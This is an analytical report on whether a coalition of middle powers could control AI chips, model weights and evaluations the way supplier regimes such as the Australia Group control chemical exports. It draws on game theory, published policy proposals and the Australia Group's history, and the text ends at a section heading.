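# Could a coalition of middle powers control frontier AI as supplier groups control chemical exports?

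## What supplier groups do and what an AI group could control

Export controls are national laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since the 1970s, states that make such items have coordinated their controls through four informal groups, or supplier regimes. Members agree on what to control and then apply the agreement through their own laws, without a treaty. One of the four, the Australia Group, was formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Australia has always chaired it.

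Artificial intelligence also depends on items that only some states can supply. Could states other than the United States and China form a similar group to control AI chips and chipmaking tools, trained models, or the tests that models undergo? Much of a supplier group's work happens when a company asks permission to ship something.

### One order for a listed chemical

Suppose a trading company in a country outside the Australia Group orders twenty tonnes of a chemical from a manufacturer in a member state. The chemical has ordinary industrial uses but is also an ingredient of a nerve agent, so it is on the group's control list, the agreed list of items that need an export licence. The list binds the manufacturer only through national law, so each member has to write it into its own. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this. It amended its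 regulations to reflect the decisions of four Australia Group meetings in 2023 and 2024.

The manufacturer therefore applies to its own government. The official who handles the application works from factors in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). These include whether any of the parties have taken part in clandestine procurement, whether the stated use makes sense, whether the broker can produce an authenticated certificate that names the final user, and whether any government has refused that user before. The official also considers how well the buyer's country controls its own exports, and needs some assurance that the goods will not be re-exported, that the receiving government would control any re-export under the same guidelines, or that it will ask for consent first.

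Under the guidelines, a government refuses the licence if it judges that someone intends to use the chemical for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Each government makes this judgment for itself. Refusal is supposed to be the exception. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, an overview by a US non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, members deny an export only when they have a particular concern about diversion.

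In this case the trading company cannot show who will use the chemical, and the official refuses the licence. The government then sends the other members a denial notification, a confidential report of the refusal. Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025) that members could not coordinate much without these reports, and that a state must have a system for handling them in order to join.

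The buyer now tries a manufacturer in a second member state. Under the no-undercut rule, a member may license an export that is "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused, but only after consulting that member. For a chemical, the phrase means the same substance going to the same consignee. The second government contacts the first and hears its reasons. It may still approve the sale, because the first government has no veto. The information it has received and the awkwardness of overruling a partner discourage it from doing so.

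A determined buyer can get around this in several ways. It can order through a new front company, which does not count as the same consignee. It can wait, since the duty to consult ends when the refusal expires or the first government rescinds it. It can also go to a supplier in a country outside the group, which has no duty to consult.

A buyer can also order a substitute that is not on the list. The regimes have catch-all controls for such cases. If the authorities suspect that an unlisted item is meant for weapons, they inform the exporter, who must then apply for a licence. If the exporter learns of such a purpose, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Catch-all controls depend heavily on intelligence and on careful exporters, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*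 points out. The no-undercut rule does not cover them. The Australia Group encourages its members to share information about catch-all refusals, but a second government may approve the same sale without consulting anyone. Coordination is therefore weakest for goods that are too new or too unusual to be on a list, which would include a good deal of AI.

*Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), by Christopher Casey of the US Congressional Research Service, gives two reasons governments accept the paperwork. A control achieves little if the buyer can get the same item elsewhere, and a country that imposes a control alone loses the sale to its competitors.

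### The four regimes

The membership figures below come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants*, the Australia Group chair's statement (2026), the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Message on the Occasion of the 35th Anniversary* and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

| Regime | Subject | Members | Who runs it | United States | Russia | China |
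|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | 48 states | A chair country (Argentina in 2025/26); Japan is the point of contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group (1985) | Chemical and biological weapons and related dual-use items | 42 states and the EU | Australia, as permanent chair and secretariat | Yes | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 states | A chair country; France is the point of contact | Yes | Yes | No |
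| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 states | A chair country (South Korea in 2026) and a secretariat in Vienna | Yes | Yes | No |

All four supplier groups decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry on a control list. Russia has done this in the three groups it belongs to. After Russia vetoed new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a growing number of states and the EU adopted them on their own, as SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records.

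The United States was a founding member of all four regimes and, according to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, writing for SIPRI in June 2026, the leading member until recently. Australia's long chairmanship is good evidence that a middle power can organise a supplier regime, but it doesn't show that one can work without a superpower, because the United States has belonged to Australia's group from the start.

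A state can adhere to a regime without joining it by declaring that it will apply the regime's guidelines and lists. Members do not vote on the declaration, and it gives the adherent no vote on the lists. The Australia Group has three adherents: Kazakhstan, which declared in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro, which declared in 2025. Other countries copy the lists into their law without becoming adherents. Brockmann gives Singapore and the Philippines as examples, and suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership.

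The regimes direct their controls at dangerous uses and, in principle, apply them to every destination. By contrast, from 1949 to 1994 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) worked largely out of public view to coordinate Western restrictions on trade with the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. An AI group would have to choose between these models, and the choice would affect who could join. If it controlled dangerous uses, it could in principle admit any state, including ones that may later block it, without asking members to take sides against a named country as a group like CoCom would.

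### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some rank states by wealth, population and military strength, and apply the term to those just below the great powers. Others reserve it for states that prefer to work through coalitions and international institutions. Canada, Australia and South Korea usually qualify under both definitions. Britain, France and India are harder to classify, because Britain and France have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and India has the world's largest population.

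Writers on AI often use "middle power" for countries ranking just below the United States and China. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, examines the choices open to countries that depend on American and Chinese technology. This report uses the term similarly broadly, for any state other than the United States and China with industry, law or expertise that matters to AI. That includes Britain, France, India and Japan, as well as the Netherlands, which a ranking by size might leave out but which is home to a leading maker of chipmaking machines. The report treats the EU as a bloc and Taiwan as a supplier economy, since many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state.

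Middle powers want different things because some sell the machines, some mainly buy chips, and some have little to offer except a large market and a capable regulator. The Chatham House paper describes four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by drawing on several sources of AI. A supplier coalition would combine specialisation with shared sovereignty. A government aligned with Washington or Beijing would be an uncertain member, because the coalition might have to refuse that superpower something.

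### What control would mean for compute, weights and evaluations

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the tools needed to make the chips. Of the three things a coalition might control, it is the most like a chemical. A chipmaking machine is a physical object that has to cross a border, and an official can license or refuse its export. The control list would define it by technical parameters, as the missile regime does. Members of that regime agree to refuse, in all but exceptional cases, exports of any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An entry for chips could similarly set a processing speed.

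Such a licence has the most effect at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace. Even there, a company that cannot import chips may be able to rent time on them in a foreign data centre, which a rule about shipments would not cover. Middle powers also cannot always set the terms themselves. The United States' foreign direct product rule extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, so a manufacturer in Europe or Asia may need a licence from Washington as well as from its own government.

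Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a file of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A government can restrict that access, as the United States did when it cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026. Other developers publish the file. Once people have downloaded such an open-weight model, refusing an export licence will not get the copies back. Export controls can cover such transfers, since the Australia Group guidelines already include "intangible" ones, such as technical knowledge sent by email. The greater difficulty for middle powers is that they can withhold only what they have, and American and Chinese companies dominate the development of advanced models.

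An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testers might check whether a model will help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A government could use evaluations as a control by requiring one before a developer may sell a model in its territory. This is a condition on imports, so even a country with no chip industry could impose it. How well it works depends on the size of the market, because a developer that disliked the test could sell elsewhere.

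All three would face a problem that the existing regimes already have with new technology. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium attributes their slowness in this area to the speed of technical change, the lack of agreed standards that could serve as list parameters, and disagreement about how serious the risks are and what controls would cost domestic industry. Processing speed can be measured in units, but governments have not agreed on a comparable measure of a model's danger. When the Australia Group met in June 2026, its participants discussed artificial intelligence among other emerging technologies, but the chair's statement records only that they noted its benefits and risks.

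### Three tests of success

A coalition could succeed through denial, adoption or influence. Denial means that the target fails to get the technology, or gets it later, at a higher price or in a worse version. Adoption means that states outside the coalition write its standard into their own law and enforce it. Influence means that the United States or China acts differently because of what the coalition has done. These three tests apply to a chemical list, a chip licence or a model evaluation.

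A coalition can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Denial requires only control of supply. If only one country could make a machine, that country could keep it from a buyer even if no other government copied its rules. Rules can also be widely adopted without denying anyone the goods. Many countries use the Australia Group's lists, yet a buyer may still find a supplier in a country that does not, or learn to make the chemical at home.

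A widely used standard also does not necessarily change how a superpower behaves. In a white paper at the end of 2025, China stressed its engagement with the regimes, but Bromley and Maletta found that its own export controls go far beyond the regimes' lists. They also report that the United States has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. They want middle powers to strengthen the regimes but conclude that these states can do little to influence China or the United States directly.

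Denial can even change a state's conduct for the worse by provoking retaliation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2018. Since 2023, China has responded with its own controls on critical minerals, which disrupted supply chains well beyond the two countries. A coalition that withheld chipmaking tools might provoke similar retaliation from a superpower.

Influence is also the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Customs records may show whether goods arrived, and anyone can compare a country's law with a published control list. But to credit a coalition with a change in US or Chinese policy, we need some idea of what that government would have done without it, and governments seldom say they gave way to smaller states.

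## Theory and proposals on coalitions without a superpower

A government that refuses an export licence bears the cost of the lost sale alone, but all supplier countries share the resulting security, including those that refuse nothing. Economists study such problems with repeated games, which are models of players who repeatedly face the same choice and can react to what the others did last time.

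### A repeated game among suppliers

In this illustrative game with invented numbers, n countries can each make a certain machine. In every period a buyer offers p for one machine, and all the suppliers would prefer that the buyer not have it. If they all refuse, each gains security that it values at v. If one sells, it earns the full p once. From the next period on, the others sell too, so each of the n suppliers earns p/n a period and none gets v.

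Governments care less about later periods than about the present one. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. Holding back for good is then worth v + dv + d²v and so on, which adds up to v/(1−d). Undercutting is worth p now and p/n in every later period, which adds up to p + dp/(n(1−d)). Multiplying both by (1−d) shows that a supplier does at least as well by holding back when

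v ≥ (1−d)p + dp/n

The first term on the right comes from the one sale an undercutter takes for itself, and the second comes from its share of the trade afterwards.

If p is 100 and d is 0.9, each of three suppliers must value denial at 40 a period (10 + 30). With fifteen suppliers the figure drops to 16 (10 + 6), because each supplier in a larger group could hope to earn less if the group broke up. The security they gain by keeping a machine from a buyer is not divided among them, so it doesn't shrink as the group grows. Price-fixing cartels usually get harder to hold together as they grow, because their members divide a profit and each one's reward for loyalty shrinks as others join.

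| Number of suppliers | Value of denial needed (d = 0.9) | Value of denial needed (d = 0.5) | Chance that all hold, if each holds with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 40 | 67 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 0.46 |

Nobody can undercut a single supplier, so it weighs the value of denying the machine against the full price it could charge. A country with a monopoly can therefore deny the machine by itself, but it also gives up the most money by doing so.

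The third column describes governments that give the next period half the weight of this one. A government might do so because it faces an election or expects AI to advance so fast that next year's arrangements will hardly matter. Most of the large group's advantage then disappears, because the one-off sale matters most in their decision.

The model also assumes that the other suppliers notice an undercutter immediately. If they took one period longer, the undercutter would collect two full sales, and with d at 0.9 the thresholds would rise to 46 for three suppliers and 24 for fifteen. Denial notifications and the no-undercut rule help shorten that delay.

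A group can keep a reluctant member by paying it. Suppose two of three suppliers value denial at 50 a period and the third values it at 30. The third would undercut the others, because it needs at least 40 to hold back. If the other two each pay it 5 a period for as long as it holds back, it gets 40 and they keep 45 each. The existing regimes have no fund for such payments. A coalition on AI would probably need one, because the cost of refusing to sell chipmaking tools would fall on a handful of countries.

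### The weakest link and outside supply

The game assumes that all suppliers are identical and rational. Real governments change, give in to lobbying and make mistakes, and a single sale can defeat a denial. If each supplier independently keeps to the denial with probability 0.95, all three do so with probability 0.86, but all fifteen with probability only 0.46. For the group of fifteen to do as well as the group of three, each member would have to keep to the denial with probability 0.99.

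This calculation assumes that governments fail independently of one another. If a superpower pressured all of them at once, they would be likely to fail together, and the size of the group would matter less than what the superpower could threaten or offer.

Adding members reduces each supplier's temptation to defect but creates more places where the denial can fail. A coalition that wants to deny something does best with a few suppliers that all care a great deal about the result. Size matters less to a coalition that wants others to adopt a standard, because one defection leaves everyone else's laws in force.

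If a coalition has a share s of the market and suppliers outside it can replace a fraction r of what it withholds, it cuts total supply by s(1−r). A coalition with 90% of a market therefore cuts supply by only 45% if outsiders can replace half of what it withholds, while one with 60% cuts supply by 54% if outsiders can replace only a tenth.

The fraction r also grows over time, because a buyer that cannot import has a reason to build its own industry. The 90% coalition might cut supply by 81% at first, when outsiders can replace a tenth of what it withholds, but by only 36% later, when they can replace three-fifths. Such a denial delays the buyer, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the item is to copy.

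### Chokepoints and the power around them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few states can cut others off from global networks. Many networks grow unevenly, so a few nodes end up with far more connections than the rest. A state that controls such a node can deny an adversary access to the network (the "chokepoint effect") and collect valuable information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

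Farrell and Newman argue that a state with a central company on its soil can do this only if it has effective jurisdiction over the company and domestic institutions and norms suited to using the company's central position. They tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

SWIFT is also a warning to middle powers about the first condition. The company is based in Belgium and subject to EU law. The EU wanted trade with Iran to continue after the United States restored sanctions in 2018, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks because it had more to fear from the United States than from the EU.

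*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and records who occupies each one. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four, including chip assembly and testing, are located in Vietnam. According to the report, neither a company's headquarters nor its activity on a country's territory is enough on its own to give that country's government control. A firm may answer to its home government, to the government of the country where its factory stands, or to the United States through the foreign direct product rule.

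On this theory, a middle power can deny a technology to a much larger state if it hosts a central supplier, has legal authority over that supplier, and is willing to use it. The Netherlands comes closest to meeting these conditions. Chatham House describes the Dutch company ASML as the world's only provider of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the most advanced chips. The panopticon effect could also help, since a government can learn who is ordering such machines by licensing them, and what AI models can do by testing them before release. A country that mainly buys chips and models controls no central node, so on this theory it is unlikely to be able to deny anything.

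In *States and Markets* (1988), the British scholar Susan Strange distinguished relational power, the ability to get another party to do something it would not otherwise do, from structural power, the ability to shape the framework in which everyone else has to operate. Her four main structures were security, production, finance and knowledge. A state that dominates several of them can often get its way without threatening anyone, because the options open to others already suit it.

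A Dutch threat to withhold machines would be an exercise of relational power in one part of the production structure. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and American companies and investors dominate AI financing. Strange's account therefore predicts that the United States would respond in another field, where it is stronger. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, gives as examples tariffs on unrelated goods and an end to intelligence cooperation on which Europeans rely in the war in Ukraine.

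Strange's approach is more encouraging about rules. A large market can set conditions for sellers, which is a modest form of structural power, and a coalition of buyers could use this power to spread a standard.

### Developers as the target

Governments designed the chemical regime to restrain importers that lacked the technology. A buyer that wanted nerve agents had to import ingredients and equipment, so suppliers could keep it from starting by refusing to sell. But the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a coalition of middle powers would be trying to restrain the states that are furthest ahead.

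Denial therefore cannot take away what the coalition's target already has. Chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working after the last licence expired. A refusal could only delay later generations of chips, and the target's own industry would be among the outside suppliers replacing what the coalition withholds.

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes mutual dependence between the United States and middle powers. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply American industry with lithography systems, optics, wafers and memory chips, and rely on American processors, models and cloud services. If they restricted their exports, the United States could retaliate by cutting off that technology, whereas Iraq had no comparable leverage over the countries that refused to sell it chemicals.

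The motives also differ. The members of a chemical regime can all agree that they do not want a hostile government to have nerve gas, but few American allies want the United States to have worse AI, particularly if that would give China the lead. In the game, v may be close to zero or even negative for many of the suppliers that matter. It may be higher when China is the target, but the United States already organises that denial.

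Some of the published proposals would use trade to restrain the leading developers, and others would use it to secure a share of what those developers make.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, propose a binding treaty through which middle powers would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that a middle power can neither win the race to build it nor halt that race alone. Its remaining option is to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, which they call the "Vassal's Wager". This option also fails if the superpower loses control of the AI it builds.

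The treaty's members would put comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If a country outside the agreement crossed a defined red line in AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

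The treaty would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. On rough figures, the EU and India together would meet both conditions. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which make much of what goes into an advanced chip, would not, because together they have under 3% of the world's people. The threshold thus measures market size and is a poor guide to whether the coalition could deny anyone chips.

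The two organisations expect the coalition to gain strength as it grows, since each new member makes staying outside more damaging. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last to hold out would face isolation. They count on the penalties being predictable and on members sharing the retaliation.

In the earlier game, suppliers can withstand pressure from a superpower more easily if they share the losses. Suppose the superpower can inflict losses of 60 a period on suppliers that hold back. If it targets only one of fifteen suppliers, that country must value denial at 76 instead of 16 to keep holding back. If the fifteen share the loss equally, each bears 4 and the threshold rises only to 20. But the superpower chooses whom to hit, so equal sharing would require large payments between governments.

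To tell who has crossed a red line, the proposal relies on a separate verification system, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by MIRI, a US non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. However, the United States and China would lead that agreement, and their consent would let inspectors visit their data centres. A coalition of middle powers would have no such access until its pressure had worked, and until then it would have to judge violations from intelligence and public information.

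In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the paper behind the proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to change superpower conduct, but considers the plan impossible to sell. The plan would commit governments to everything at once, with no way to back out, while any member that defected could expect a great reward. The United States could offer a defector chips and models that the other members had lost access to. In the game, such an offer means a larger p, and the superpower can raise p whenever it likes.

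The proposal's defenders could answer that its threshold spares governments heavy burdens until enough others have joined, and that the penalties start small. That eases the fear of moving first, but it doesn't remove the incentive to leave later. The two organisations also acknowledge that once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept huge temporary losses to reach it, and even complete isolation may not deter it. MIRI concedes that leaders under its own agreement might weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the deal. It suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which governments can take before they are ready for the rest.

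### The case for national interest

Leicht's disagreement goes beyond this one treaty. He thinks that middle powers can no longer much influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that AI safety advocates weaken themselves by asking for it. His argument is more about influence than about withholding supplies.

Leicht argues that a government can most easily use its consumer market to shape foreign products when officials write the rules quietly and companies adjust before politicians notice. He sees the EU's data protection law as having succeeded this way. He argues that AI is now too prominent for this to happen again, because a developer that finds a rule burdensome can quickly enlist the US administration's help. He adds that publicly describing foreign law as a way to put pressure on America has made Americans more hostile both to such law and to AI safety.

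He would have middle powers focus on domestic policy. They could build defences against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, and protect their economies when revenue moves from domestic workers to American companies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly see these countries' opportunity in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

This programme is easier to start than a treaty because it requires much less of other governments. But national measures give limited protection against some of the dangers the treaty is meant to address. A country can improve its defences against cyberattacks, but if a developer elsewhere loses control of a very capable system, good adoption policy at home may not help much. Leicht replies that middle powers have no workable way to prevent this anyway, and that trying would take effort away from other work.

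Leicht writes that countries with substantial positions in the semiconductor supply chain have "real leverage" to interfere with AI development, but that using it would be "economically suicidal". In another essay, *The Awareness Gap*, he warns that countries left behind by AI might use that leverage anyway, with controls on ASML's machines as one "desperation move". If he is right, the coalition is most likely to form when its members have least to lose, and by then they would probably struggle to organise anything lasting.

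### Leverage for access

A strategy of adopting foreign models works only if countries can get access to them. In June 2026, a US order cut off foreign access to two models less than two weeks after their American developer, Anthropic, had announced that it was offering the stronger one to institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026). Washington later lifted the restriction, but the analysis treats it as a sign of what could follow if models become more powerful.

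They recommend that each middle power choose a strategy according to how fast AI advances and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open-source alternatives. Combining the two variables gives four scenarios. Leverage is most valuable in "Chokepoint World", where progress is rapid and the best models are hard to copy. The United States would then have the means and the motive to ration access, but it might be reluctant to cut off a country that makes something American developers need.

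This strategy uses a chokepoint in the opposite way from a chemical export regime. The supplier country hopes never to refuse a sale, and the strategy succeeds if technology keeps flowing to that country. It might pass the test of influence, because it aims to change how the United States treats the supplier. It would not slow a dangerous project and might speed one up, since the supplier has promised to keep supplying it.

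Bargaining for access to models may also split a coalition, because each supplier wants access for itself and the United States can offer it separately. If the Netherlands and Japan agreed to withhold tools until all members received a new model, the United States could offer the model to Japan alone in return for its tools. Japan would gain by accepting, and the members with nothing to sell would not get the model.

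Leverage can also diminish over time. In the interview with Reed, Leicht favours owning bottlenecks in the supply chain but considers this an imperfect solution, because the United States would still hold more leverage and would have an incentive to build its own replacements. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that sources of leverage are valuable in almost every scenario, and advise governments to keep other options open until they see which scenario occurs. Even a few years of leverage could help a country that uses them to reduce its own dependence.

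### Joint capacity

Brookings starts from the same dependence but rejects threats, arguing that using lithography or memory chips to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It proposes "modular sovereignty", under which countries would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, and keep national control over how they use the results.

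The plan depends on public purchasing. Participating governments would bind themselves to buy from one another's suppliers, giving those companies revenue to borrow against. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other services where buyers care who operates a system and under which country's law. They would lose on price to China, which accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

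Such a group could spread a standard, because a company that wanted the members' contracts would have to meet their conditions on security and control. It might also make its members harder to coerce, and so make a later supplier coalition more credible. The group itself would not deny the superpowers anything.

Money is one obstacle. The Brookings paper estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national instruments can provide tens of billions. Five American companies alone expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The other obstacle is that the hardware is still American. Noetra, a Japanese project that the paper considers a promising start, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, all exposed to US jurisdiction. The paper suggests stockpiling chips, making software easy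 to move between providers and keeping open-weight models in reserve. It accepts that these measures would not close the gap, but argues that they would make it harder for any one government to halt the group's most important systems.

Leicht told Reed that going further and building a competitive frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years and need roughly 3 million advanced chips, with the price rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The wealthy democracies other than the United States could afford it. But the chips are American, and so are the best coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of the programming in leading laboratories. Washington could withhold both. To prevent that, the participants would probably have to threaten to restrict supplies such as Dutch chipmaking machines, which is the kind of pressure the Brookings plan rules out.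 Leicht does not expect the project to happen.

Existing American arrangements may leave less room for even the modest version. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed a related American statement on AI. The draft says a government cannot combine a commitment to Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Governments that also join Beijing's rival organisation would face exclusion from the US-led coalition, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026).

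The immediate concern was probably Kazakhstan, which has joined both. But Brookings notes that the draft does not name China, so officials could apply the same wording to an independent coalition of American allies. Reuters could not determine whether the State Department would send the letter. If it does, governments will have to consider the drawbacks of joining such a coalition before it has imposed any controls.

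### A coalition of democracies

One way to avoid this conflict is to put the United States inside the group. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of AI models above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks, and governments could block a model that failed.

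Internationally, Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their regulation, share chips and semiconductor technology with trusted partners, and deny both to adversaries. The Decoder, a technology news site, compares this to Cold War thinking, and the proposal resembles CoCom more than the Australia Group. Of these proposals, it is the most likely to keep the technology from adversaries, because the United States would restrict its own chips and models alongside its allies' machines. But it could restrain only China and other outsiders. It would give the middle powers no way to stop an American developer that the US government did not want to stop.

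Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, objects that the dangers would not be confined to member countries. A pathogen designed with AI would threaten every country, and an accident could begin in a country the coalition had excluded. Ryan argues that verification requires inspectors to see where the risks are, and that governments are more likely to comply with rules they helped write. He cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both friends and rivals joined, and proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification.

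Ryan himself raises the main counter-argument. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. The same history could equally support having a small group act while the larger negotiation continues. The nuclear field has both a broad treaty and a supplier group, and each does things the other cannot.

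The proposal assumed that the United States would treat its partners as trusted, but an American order against Anthropic's foreign users soon applied to allies and adversaries alike. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the essay to 11 June and the order to 12 June. If one member of a coalition controls the most important models, the others need some promise that it will keep supplying them, and the middle powers would have to find a way to enforce that promise.

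### British-led coordination

Britain has begun with a smaller step, a partnership with Canada on AI security. In *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced that the two countries would share information on the risks of frontier AI, work together on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations. A week later, Chatham House published *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which presents cooperation as a need that other middle powers increasingly recognise and calls on the UK to help advance it.

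None of this involves withholding anything from anyone. It would succeed most directly if other governments adopted the tests that Britain and Canada have developed. A member also gives up little by joining or leaving, which avoids the all-or-nothing commitment that Leicht criticises in the superintelligence treaty. The risk is that members will agree only to measures that none of them objects to.

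Middle powers have different interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects shifting groups of them to join particular projects, with no consistent united front, and warns that both superpowers may try to thwart them. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, accepts most of these limits but argues that middle powers can succeed by shaping part of the international system without reshaping all of it. It cites their help in sustaining trade frameworks and advancing climate commitments. This is a reasonable argument for joint testing, which has some value even if only partly adopted. It is a weaker argument for denying exports, because a single outside supplier can defeat the denial.

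Testing might give middle powers another kind of influence. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, observes that even people with access to an advanced model's weights cannot fully explain how it reaches its outputs. Regulators therefore rely on audits and certificates, as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without always knowing why a medicine works. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about their AI. Tran argues that countries with technical skill and ties to both, such as Singapore, South Korea and India, could certify systems and translate between the two countries' rules.

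Such a broker would need credibility with both sides, so it could hardly belong to a coalition that was denying chips to one of them. Tran also describes these countries as delaying commitments and hedging, which would make them unreliable partners in a supplier regime. A certificate changes a superpower's conduct only if it has a reason to want one, such as access to a market or reassurance about its rival.

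Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but adds that this too needs the support of the United States and China. In March 2026 Chatham House researchers had described such coordination as close to impossible under present conditions. They advised governments and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how they would coordinate afterwards.

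## The Australia Group as a case history

The Australia Group began after a crisis that governments had not planned for. In March 1984 a UN team reported that Iraq had used mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun against Iranian forces, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Iraq had bought much of what it needed to make these weapons through ordinary trade. Its mustard gas, for example, required thiodiglycol, which the textile industry then used heavily, according to *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025), a commentary from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA.

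In April 1984 several governments began to require export licences for some of these chemicals. Each drew up its own list, and buyers soon tried to exploit the differences. The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, which the secretariat wrote in about 1999, dates Australia's proposal for a meeting to April 1985. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June.

Australia asked very little of the fifteen participants, who already had controls and met to compare them and make them more alike. According to the Australia Group's *History*, they agreed only that it was worth exploring how their existing controls could work better. They also had something to gain, because a government that already makes its companies apply for licences will want their foreign competitors to face the same rule.

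### What Australia and the United States contributed

Australia had the technical knowledge to write a list of precursors, the chemicals from which weapons are made, years before anyone asked for one. Bob Mathews, a scientist in its defence research organisation, had studied chemical agents and their precursors as part of his job between 1968 and 1978. He drafted the group's first list of precursors in 1985 and another for manufacturing equipment a few years later. The historian David Lee tells this story in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), which has the same title as Brockmann's paper.

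Australia has also done most of the administration. The secretariat is a head and a few policy officers in the foreign ministry in Canberra, and other Australian agencies chair the technical meetings. Brockmann believes this arrangement has preserved the group's institutional knowledge and allowed it to pursue long projects. The other regimes have sometimes struggled to find a chair, and often limit new initiatives to those they can finish in a year.

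The disadvantage is that one country bears most of the cost, and the others may come to rely on it to set the agenda. When Brockmann checked the group's website in 2025, its news section seemed several years out of date. In return, Australian politicians can take some of the credit. The Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025) describes the group as part of the Labor Party's legacy.

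The United States has supplied much of the information that members share, in a regular session, about suspicious purchases and particular countries' weapons programmes. A leaked cable from US Embassy Paris (2006) records 50 presentations at the June 2006 meeting, of which the United States gave 20. Only 13 of the 39 member states presented in the main session. These figures cover one meeting, and the number of presentations is a poor measure of their value. Still, few middle powers have intelligence services that could have replaced the American contribution.

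American officials also maintain the handbook that explains the control lists to licensing and customs staff in other countries. The United States has a large chemical industry, so if it had stayed out of the group in 1985, a buyer whom European governments turned away could have gone to American companies.

### Meetings, lists and the 2002 guidelines

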